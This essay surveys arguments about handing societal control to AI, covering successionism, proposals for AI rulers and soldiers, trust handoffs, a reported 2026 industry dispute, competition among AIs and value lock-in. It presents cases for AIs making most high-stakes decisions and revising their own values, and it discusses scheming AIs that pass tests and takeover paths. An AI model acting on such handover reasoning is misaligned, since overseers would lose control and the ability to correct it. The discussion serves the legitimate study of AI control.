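One reply is that human wisdom improves far more slowly than AI, so nobody will wait. This prediction may well be true, but it doesn't show that people shouldn't wait.

In *Human Extinction* (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres distinguished terminal extinction, in which our species disappears, from final extinction, in which it disappears without leaving successors. An AI developer who promises to prevent human extinction may be promising only to prevent final extinction, which would not protect anyone now alive.

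A participant in *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* points out that successionists need not want to maximise one quantity, such as intelligence or entropy, regardless of the result, though opponents sometimes describe them that way. A successionist might simply want to replace every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, a model whose character they like. This version avoids absurd results such as a universe of uniform gas, but it would kill just as many people.

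### Soldiers, presidents and angels

Alexander describes five forms of handover, from weakest to strongest. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists them as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

Kemalist AI is a proposal to make AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself, in response to the danger of obedient machines. Alexander thinks democracy survives partly because a would-be tyrant needs workers and soldiers, and AI could replace both. If AI soldiers obey the president, the president can seize power at any time, and requiring several high officials to approve each order would still let those officials seize power together. If the chance of such a takeover is 1% a year, the chance that democracy survives for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Alexander can imagine a system in which most voters approve every military order with private digital keys, but he doesn't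 expect anyone to build it.

The name refers to Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish Republic. Turkish history shows the plan's weakness, which is that soldiers loyal to a principle have to decide when a government has betrayed it. The Turkish army saw itself as the guardian of Atatürk's principles. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and after the 1960 coup the new rulers hanged the former prime minister, Adnan Menderes. Alexander recognises that his AI soldiers would also have to make this decision, so relying on them would be a form of handover, and a more permanent one than relying on human soldiers.

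In *President Claude*, Alexander imagines that voters have changed the constitution so that AI can stand for election, and a perfectly aligned Claude 10 is running against four human politicians. It cannot lie, wants only to serve the public, and agrees with you more than any of its rivals do. He asks what reason you would have to vote for someone else. He sees the state as a service provider, and if robots can collect rubbish better than people, they may also be able to govern better. Wanting a human president anyway seems to him like a kind of nationalism.

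Residents can easily see whether a robot has collected the rubbish, but a president also helps decide what the country should try to achieve, and voters disagree about that even when they have all the facts. Voters also couldn't know that the AI candidate was as good as Alexander stipulates. Still, an elected AI would have to stand for re-election, so this proposal keeps more human control than its name suggests, unless the AI could talk voters into keeping it in office.

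In the Parliament of Angels, every citizen trains an AI on her political opinions and sends it to vote on laws for her. Alexander gives the example of a Californian ballot measure called the End Homelessness Act, which gives one cent to ending homelessness and, hidden near the bottom of the text, $10 billion to a special interest. A busy voter might support it, but her AI would read to the end. She could still overrule her AI and vote herself. This system protects her influence better than a single AI ruler would. But if her AI cast thousands of votes a year after long negotiations with millions of other AIs, she would seldom know when to overrule it.

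The Night Watchman proposal takes its name from political theorists' term for a state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. The God proposal, which Teslo thinks Alexander prefers, goes much further. She quotes him asking why people who were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned shouldn't tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit", and asks how they could ever be satisfied of its alignment.

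All five proposals reduce the danger from people who give orders to AI, but not the danger from people who train it. An engineer who secretly trained AI soldiers to be loyal to her would control the army more completely than any general has. And if a society handed everything to one AI, an attacker would need to capture only that system.

### Letting AI work out what is right

Alexander mostly wants AI to serve people's interests as people themselves see them. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) takes a position closer to successionism in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The essay argues that AIs should make nearly all high-stakes decisions and should change their values when they find good moral arguments for doing so.

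Those who favour handing power to AI argue that it would have three advantages over humans. Developers can design AIs to be virtuous, whereas evolution did not select humans for virtue. AIs will also be more intelligent, and fast enough to deal with dangers that arise too quickly for human governments. The case for moral reflection is that the choice of values greatly affects how good the future would be. Bentham's Bulldog compares an optimal world, organised around the correct values, with a compromise world that balances several reasonable moral theories and an unguided world that resembles the present. In this comparison, the compromise world would have less than 10% of the value of the optimal one, and the unguided world less than 10% of the value of the compromise.

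On those figures, an unguided world has less than 1% of the possible value. If a failed handover were worth nothing, handing over power would be justified even with a 1% chance of producing the best world. But if an ordinary human future were worth half as much as the best one, that chance would have to exceed 50%. The conclusion depends almost entirely on these ratios, which the essay presents as guesses. A failed handover could also be worse than nothing, for example if the AI filled the galaxy with minds that suffered.

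The essay sets six conditions. People should have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. The AIs should be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, but otherwise stable in what they want. They should be far more intelligent than people before they make most decisions, and should first have done well at something less important, such as running a company.

Some of these conditions are testable, but nobody has a set of known correct answers to ethical questions against which to check an AI's. Professional philosophers could judge whether an AI argues better than they do, but they still disagree about questions such as whether it is good to create additional happy people. Even if there are moral truths and a superintelligence would find them, it might not act on them. The conditions are also in tension, because tests can examine the AI's present values, but the plan requires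 an AI that may reason its way to different ones.

Bentham's Bulldog compares handing power to AI to electing a representative. Voters can remove a representative who turns out badly, but in most of the essay's scenarios people could not remove the AIs. In one scenario, digital minds get the vote and gradually become the majority. This would extend a liberal principle to beings who may deserve it, but a company able to make nine billion copies of a voting AI could quickly outvote humanity. Bentham's Bulldog replied to a similar objection that the essay defends handing power only to AIs that really are wise and virtuous.

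Humans could keep the nearby part of space while the AIs used distant galaxies for whatever was most valuable, so people who don't share the AIs' values would get something too. This resembles Bostrom's idea of reserving the Milky Way and would make the proposal much less frightening. But the AIs would have to keep the agreement, even if they later concluded, after moral reflection, that the reserve was a waste.

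### Trusting AI and letting it decide

In March 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, distinguished two kinds of handoff. In a decision handoff, AIs make decisions by themselves. In a trust handoff, AIs become able to betray people, and people have to trust them not to.

People can hand over decisions without a trust handoff, and the reverse. A hospital that lets an AI choose every patient's medicine, but checks its choices and can switch it off, has handed over decisions and kept most of its security. A government may insist that ministers sign every order while AI systems write the software for its weapons, banks and power stations. The ministers still decide, but the AIs could overthrow them. A trust handoff is easier to miss because nobody has to announce it and daily life can go on as before.

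Some supporters of handover think it could be temporary. AIs would steer humanity through the most dangerous years, interview people about their values, avoid drastic measures, and then hand decisions back. They might slow technology down, since well-meaning AIs would fear extinction as much as people do and might be better at negotiating an agreement to prevent it. People would have to preserve their parliaments, courts and ministries to be able to take decisions back.

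Under AI government, people could keep their government buildings and job titles and still lose the ability to govern. People who only review an AI's plans get little practice at making plans, and they may sound competent long after they have lost the ability. When Francisco Franco died in 1975 after ruling Spain for 36 years, King Juan Carlos inherited his powers and helped return them to an elected parliament. The king wanted to give them back, and Spain had plenty of lawyers, officials and politicians who could take over. After a century of AI government, perhaps nobody alive would have experience of tasks such as drafting a budget.

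Handing decisions back to people also wouldn't undo a trust handoff. If AIs still ran the weapons and wrote the software, they could take the decisions away again, so people would remain under their domination even with a working parliament.

Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, describes the bargain with a thought experiment. Americans can press a red button that makes China overwhelmingly the most powerful country in the world. In return they get cheap energy, new medicines and so much wealth that they may never need to work. They will hardly understand what is happening at the frontiers of science and the economy, and they can never take control back. Klein says AI developers imagine a similar bargain, with AI in China's place.

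Alexander would probably describe a refusal as nationalism. But someone with no national feeling might also refuse, because the gifts would continue only while China wanted to give them.

### Consent, mistakes and tests

Teslo objects to handover mainly because most of humanity has not agreed to it, and she can't see what democracy would mean afterwards. Supporters can partly answer this by asking for a vote. A public that elected an AI for four years would have consented in the ordinary way. A vote to give up control permanently is harder to defend, because it would bind people not yet born, who would never get a vote. If a company built an AI and let it take charge, nobody outside the company would have consented.

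On the republican view of freedom, good government can't make up for this. People who care only about results will be less troubled by it, but they have to worry more about mistakes. Suppose they are 95% sure an AI is safe, and ten more years of research would make them 99% sure. If a bad handover is worth nothing, they should wait as long as the delay loses less than about 4% of the value of a good one. For someone thinking about a future that reaches distant galaxies, a ten-year delay loses almost nothing. But at 60 million deaths a year, 7.5% of the people now alive would die in that time, so someone who counted only them, and who thought the AI could prevent every death, would hand over at once. A real AI would probably prevent fewer deaths, and a smaller benefit would favour waiting.

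The sum also assumes that nothing terrible happens during the ten years. Supporters of handover fear that human governments with powerful AI could start a war or set up a permanent dictatorship in that time. This is probably their best argument, because keeping people in charge is dangerous too, though the damage from a human government may be easier to repair.

Tests may do little to make people surer. An AI that wanted power would have every reason to behave well until it got it. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be good or bad, a good one always passes its tests, and a clever bad one passes 90% of the time. After it passes, the chance that it is bad is

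0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%.

The tests have lowered the danger only from 50% to 47%. Researchers could do better by reading the AI's goals from its internal workings, or by catching bad AIs when they believe nobody is watching. If bad AIs passed the tests only 1% of the time, the danger would fall to about 1%. So whether handover could ever be reasonable depends largely on how good these methods become, and on whether they still work on systems much more intelligent than the people using them.

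### The dispute of November 2026

The argument reached a wider public through Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. In a lecture at Harvard on 22 October, he described a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will inevitably replace humans as the main force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports him saying that people shared this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. He urged his audience to reject the consensus. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a version of the lecture that OpenAI published on 18 November, Ball noted that he was speaking for himself.

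A week later, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that a common view inside Anthropic favoured giving some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions described a consensus among some employees that people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems. The headline referred to surrendering human free will, which is much stronger than anything the sources said.

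Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. In 2024 he suggested that AIs might one day lead research projects and give orders to humans, and that one possible future economy would let AIs distribute resources. He also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An old Anthropic slide, made public through a lawsuit, contained the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". It appears in brackets in a question about the company's vision for the next 5, 10 and 15 years, so it may have been a joke.

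Amodei replied the same day. In a statement that NDTV Profit printed in full, he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will to AI. People have long defended autocracy as faster and more efficient than democracy, he wrote, and the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and said he wants AI to do more of some tasks and less of others. He defended an earlier remark about autonomous weapons by noting that Anthropic had refused to let its existing models control them. An Anthropic spokesperson had already told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

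Rival companies had been arguing the opposite. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". He doubted that people would accept even a cure for cancer if it meant giving up all their autonomy and control, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic CEO 否認要 AI 接管人類意志 批同行自動化路線無異* (2026). Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Neither named Anthropic. Amodei, who also named no one, accused some chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automated just as much as his. None of the companies was neutral, because they were competing for customers and investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

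Researchers at both companies publicly took the same position as their employers. Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, disavowed the silent consensus. Boaz Barak of OpenAI argued that people should keep control of AI.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing, despite his denial, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. He also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours handover. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published it, and an impression formed that quickly can't replace a survey. Nothing Mills quotes shows that Amodei wants AI to govern, and Amodei has repeatedly called for democratic control of AI. The claim about his employees may be true, but outsiders can't check it.

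The public statements were mostly about decisions and did not address trust. Citing Anthropic's share-sale documents, unwire.hk reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. People at Anthropic still decide what to build, but they rely on Claude not to sabotage it. Any company that automates its programming to this extent has gone some way towards a trust handoff, whatever its chief executive thinks of handover.

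### Whether anyone has another plan

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the denial as consistent with Amodei's record, but thinks it leaves the main problem unsolved. In *AI #197*, he wrote that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." He argues that if companies build superintelligence, competition will push people to let it make more and more decisions. He thinks every alternative he knows of is unstable or worse than handover, except not building superintelligence.

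As an alternative, Ball wants society to stop creating the kinds of AI that could take control, to keep information about advanced AI within a trusted group, and perhaps to nationalise the industry, according to Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. The student magazine objects that this would give a few companies and the government a monopoly, which is the concentration of power that Alexander wants to avoid.

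Barak's plan is to keep dangerous systems from getting too far ahead by using aligned AIs to watch the others. Any misaligned AI would have to remain too weak to endanger the world. He says people will not manage this on the present path. Mowshowitz praised his account but pointed out that it needs a limit on the speed of AI progress, and that Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce one. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has made the more modest request that governments quickly find out how much AI companies have automated their own research, which would at least let outsiders see a handoff coming.

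On 30 November, OpenAI and Anthropic moved towards limits on AI. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed to restrict how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with new safeguards before systems cross each threshold. Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to improve later ones. If a frontier model appeared every three months, the wait would take up about 15% of each interval.

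These steps are concrete, and OpenAI's proposal addresses the problem Mowshowitz raised with Barak's plan. But Business Standard also reports that OpenAI wants industry-wide standards, because a company that stops to test its systems falls behind one that doesn't. Rivals have not yet agreed to any. OpenAI's thresholds would also rise as safeguards improved, so people would eventually have to decide whether to trust a system they could no longer follow.

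## Whether benevolence would last over the long run

Suppose people trust such a system and turn out to be right. The AI civilisation that grows from it cares about human beings for their own sake, cures their diseases and leaves them to run their own towns. A thousand years later, its members will have replaced or rewritten themselves many times. They might have changed their minds about being kind, or members that never cared about people might have come to own nearly everything.

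### One power or many

In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge divides forecasts into "AI monotheism", in which one AI improves itself until nothing can rival it, and "AI polytheism", in which many AIs compete. A single dominant AI could be kind without losing its position, since it could devote a tenth of its resources to people for ever and nobody would overtake it. But people would depend on one set of values, and would have nobody else to turn to if those values were slightly wrong or slowly changed.

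If there are many powers, a mistake made by one is less likely to be shared by all. But each power has to keep up with the rest, so it may drop whatever slows it down. A single power would still have this problem to some degree. It might consist of millions of AI systems working in departments, and if the departments that exaggerate their needs get more computers, those departments will grow.

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, doubts that a designed superintelligence would keep any values. He describes a program that solves a sliding-tile puzzle and scores 100 points for the solution, minus one for each move. From a position two moves from the end, it can score at most 98. If it could edit its scoring rule, it could set its score to infinity without moving a tile, and would then have no reason to do anything. Menezes thinks a superintelligence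 would eventually get past any lock on its scoring rule, since a less intelligent human would have designed the lock.

Bostrom's comparison with a friend who wants to go on caring about you suggests a reply to Menezes. An AI that wants the puzzle solved will see that editing the rule leaves the puzzle unsolved. But an AI that wants only the score might edit the rule, as Menezes expects. That would also harm people who relied on it for water and medicine. Menezes makes an exception for AIs that evolve in competition with others. He thinks all their goals reduce to persisting, and that people could not control them.

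### Selection against kindness

Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others, so it can happen without DNA. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet all three conditions, because companies and armies will want different AIs for different jobs, developers will base new systems on old ones, and customers will choose the systems that work best.

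In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. The second group of agents can do everything the first can, and can also cheat when it is safe. Hendrycks expects the second group to do better in general, and so expects other companies to copy them. He calls such agents selfish, meaning only that their behaviour helps them spread, often at others' expense. Similarly, male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made lions care for every cub would soon become rare, although no lion intends this.

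AI generations could also be very short. Hendrycks suggests that millions or billions might pass in a human lifetime, so a small advantage could transform the population quickly. But selection would work against kindness only if kindness put agents at a disadvantage, and its speed would depend on the size of that disadvantage. Where courts and customers usually catch cheats, an agent known never to cheat may win more business than one that is willing to.

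### A gap of one per cent a year

Suppose a kind power and a careless one start with equal wealth, and the kind one grows more slowly by *d* a year because it looks after people. After *t* years,

kind wealth ÷ careless wealth = e^(−*dt*).

Suppose a careless power and a kind one each start with 10 terawatts, half of what humanity uses today. The careless power's energy use grows by 3% a year and the kind one's by 2%, compounded continuously.

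| Years | Kind power's share | Kind power's energy supply (terawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 |
| 100 | 27% | 74 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 220,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 4.9 billion |

After 1,000 years the kind power has almost none of the total energy, because its rival uses over a quarter of the Sun's output. But the kind power has about 28,000 times as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight. If it still cares about eight billion people, it can give each of them a longer and richer life than anyone has today.

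The kind power's small share of total wealth matters if the careless power attacks, because the kind power is then about 22,000 times weaker. It also matters when both want something in fixed supply, such as land on Earth. If land prices rise in step with the two powers' total wealth, the amount of land the kind power can buy falls with its share of that wealth. After a century it can afford only about 54% as much land as at the start. People who already own their land don't have to bid for it, but a land value tax could still force them to sell.

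Keeping people alive would slow a power's growth by far less than 1% a year. If a power would otherwise grow by 3% a year, setting aside a billionth of its income for people would slow its growth by only 3 × 10⁻¹¹ a year. Its wealth relative to a rival growing at the full 3% would take about 23 billion years to halve, longer than the universe has existed. A single early sacrifice doesn't compound either. If sparing the Earth leaves the kind power 10% smaller than its rival, and both then grow at the same rate, it stays 10% smaller.

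Competition is more likely to eliminate forms of kindness that slow down everything else. A power that waits for human approval before each decision, or that won't deceive its rivals, may fall further behind them every year. In a competitive world, people might therefore keep their lives and comforts but lose any say in how that world is run.

### Whether kind powers could keep up

A patient power need not grow more slowly. An AI that wants happy people and one that wants paperclips can both spend the first million years gathering resources, and differ only in what they finally do with them. Paul Christiano called the general idea strategy-stealing, the assumption that an agent can copy any plan that helps agents with other values gain resources.

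Patience suits an AI that cares about how many happy people there will ever be, but it suits living people much less because they need to eat in the meantime. In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave several other reasons why a good agent might be unable to copy the winning plan. The plan might involve lies, tyranny or suffering, which a good agent wants to avoid. It may also have frail humans to defend, and may lose time thinking about whether it is doing wrong. Some values may also be easier to persuade others to adopt.

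Carlsmith worried most about what he called "locusts", meaning agents that want to grow and use up resources for no further purpose. A maker of paperclips would save part of each galaxy for paperclips, but a locust might burn all of it to reach the next galaxy slightly sooner. If a locust's probes travel at 99% of the speed of light and everyone else's at 98%, the locust reaches a galaxy a billion light years away about ten million years before the others. That lead is enough to win the galaxy if the first to arrive can hold it against later arrivals.

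Carlsmith admitted that he chose these values to make the problem hard. Nobody has built an agent with them, and perhaps nobody ever will. Defence might also be so much easier than attack that other powers could keep whatever they had already settled. One reader of the talk put the chance of this at about 80%. Such an advantage would protect an established human settlement, but it would not help people who arrived late.

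Powers that dislike competition can agree to limit it, as countries sometimes agree to limit their weapons. Two paperclip-making AIs that were wasting galaxies in a race would both gain by slowing down. A "locust", which values only its own expansion, would gain nothing from such an agreement, so the others would have to stop it from growing or prevent it from existing. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could stop natural selection from shaping AI. The human body is a partial parallel, since it usually destroys cells that multiply without restraint but sometimes fails, as in cancer.

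To restrain the careless powers, the kind ones would need to act while they were still stronger. If they start with 99 times the careless powers' wealth and grow 1 percentage point a year more slowly, the two sides are equal after ln 99 ÷ 0.01, or about 460 years. With a gap of 10 percentage points, that falls to about 46 years. Carlsmith favoured a good deal of such control but also found it frightening. Whoever can stop careless AIs from growing can probably stop anyone else too, including people who simply want to live differently.

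Competition might also reward good behaviour. Shops compete by giving customers what they want, and rivals who deal with each other repeatedly often gain by being honest. Carlsmith replied that markets serve customers according to how much money they have, so they would do little for people who couldn't pay. One reader of Millidge's *When does competition lead to recognisable values* similarly argued that a clever enough AI can work out when cooperation benefits it without feeling any friendship, so competition wouldn't protect people who had nothing to offer.

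### Making kindness permanent

The surest way to protect kindness from selection would be to stop the civilisation's values from changing. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines how this could happen. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. They call a feature of the world locked in when its long-run future goes from quite uncertain to much less uncertain.

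In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill (2025) summarises how a dominant power could lock in a constitution. The power would train an AI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, store copies of that AI in many places, and make every military and police AI obey the constitution too. As the AIs in charge learned and changed, a stored copy could be restarted to check whether they had drifted from the constitution. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution.

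Human institutions lose their founders' values partly because each generation teaches the next imperfectly. Computers can copy software exactly, compare the copies and repair any that differ. Keeping several copies also protects against disasters. Suppose each of ten copies has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, and lost copies are replaced from the surviving ones before the next year. If the dangers are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. But if the original contained a mistake, all ten copies would share it.

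Rulers would not have to die either. Spain recovered its democracy after Franco died, but if he had been immortal, he might have ruled indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of his mind, and a kind ruler could do the same. A civilisation could also design its new members to share its values, so they would not want to rebel.

A ruler wouldn't need to achieve all this at once. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and that chance halves in each later period. It then has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the chance stayed at 10%, the government would have only a 12% chance of lasting twenty periods.

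Several powers could achieve lock-in without a single ruler by handing the enforcement of a treaty to AIs that all of them had inspected. If the treaty reserved the Earth for people and limited how fast anyone could grow, even a careless power would have to comply. The arrangement would combine the stability of a single power with some of the variety of many, but only if the powers could reliably read an AI's goals from its internal workings.

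A locked constitution could protect people long after most AIs had stopped caring about them, but it could equally preserve an injustice. The US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. It also bars any amendment that takes away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent, and this rule has no end date. If Madison, who owned slaves all his life, had been able to keep enforcing the Constitution as he understood it after his death, Americans would have found it much harder to abolish slavery.

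People writing a constitution today would probably make mistakes. They might protect "human beings" but leave out people who later move their minds to computers, or AI systems that can suffer. They could lock in only a few rules, such as a ban on killing, and let later generations change everything else. That seems the least risky kind of lock-in, but someone would still have to decide what counted as killing. MacAskill warns that even minimal shared norms could lead to much more extensive lock-in over time.

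MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that events within the lifetimes of people now alive will shape the very distant future. That would break sharply with the past, when almost no ruler's plans lasted more than a few centuries. He replies by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. The analogy may not hold, because a roulette wheel is designed to make the ball settle and history may have no equivalent mechanism.

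### Five long-run outcomes

If human affairs do settle, they might settle in any of these ways.

| Outcome | What people have | Main long-term danger |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Nothing | None remains |
| Protected reserve | The Earth, or part of it, and perhaps home rule | The AIs change their minds |
| Property in a machine economy | Land, shares and growing incomes | Theft, or taxes and prices they can't pay |
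| Agreed division of space | Their own star systems | A stronger neighbour attacks |
| Mixed civilisation | A part in shared institutions | AIs outnumber and outvote them |

North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, is a small example of a reserve. The Indian government forbids outsiders to approach it, and its few inhabitants live by their own rules. They had no part in making the law that protects them and couldn't stop India from repealing it. People in a reserve might likewise be free in their daily lives but still under domination.

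Property gives people more influence than a reserve does, because they can buy things, hire AIs and lend money. Their share of the economy would probably shrink, as in the example of the two powers, though they could still live well. But someone would have to keep enforcing their property rights after they had become a negligible part of the economy.

An agreed division of space could last much longer than either if star systems are easy to defend. MacAskill points out that whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely. Settlement might also start early. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output could send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. If the two powers in the example divide space by wealth at the start, the kind one gets half. If they wait a century, it gets 27%, and after 1,000 years it gets 0.005%. The careless power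 therefore has a reason to delay, unless it fears losing a war in the meantime.

In a mixed civilisation, humans, enhanced humans and AIs would share courts, companies and perhaps families. Humans would have more influence than they would on a reserve, and would be harder to treat as outsiders. But they would have no territory to fall back on if AIs copied themselves and outvoted them.

### How much would be lost

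In the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill asks whether humanity will survive and how good the future would be if it did. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, he argues that the best possible future is a very narrow target, which people would probably have to aim at deliberately. If so, many pleasant futures would achieve only a small part of what was possible.

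Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the average future in which it survives is worth 10% of the best one. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Raising the chance of survival to 90% would increase this to 9%, but raising the average value of those futures to 20% instead would increase it to 16%.

Extinction would also be a smaller loss on this way of counting than one might expect. MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that if people died out and most other mammals didn't, another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. That leaves roughly a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that this part of the universe would stay empty. If AI killed everyone, an AI civilisation would probably take humanity's place, so the long-run loss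 would depend on how much worse its values were. The deaths of eight billion people would be a terrible loss whatever came afterwards.

MacAskill's approach suggests how to compare the five outcomes, though he doesn't score them himself. If value grows in proportion to resources, even a perfect reserve on Earth adds almost nothing, because the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Nearly all the value would then depend on what the AIs did elsewhere. The same is true of a machine economy in which people own a tiny share. Dividing space equally would secure about half the value of the best future if people used their half perfectly, and possibly more if each side traded away what mattered less to it. A mixed civilisation could come close to the best future or fall far short, depending on which values prevailed in its debates.

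*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds the arguments surprisingly robust but doubts that many of the proposed measures would have the intended effect. A deeper objection is to the scale itself. The reserve scores almost nothing only if a second galaxy full of happy beings is worth as much as the first. Someone who cares most that the people who exist have good lives and govern themselves could rate a free and lasting reserve close to the best outcome. MacAskill's argument would still give that person a reason to care about lock-in, because the reserve's safety depends on the values of the AIs that protect it.
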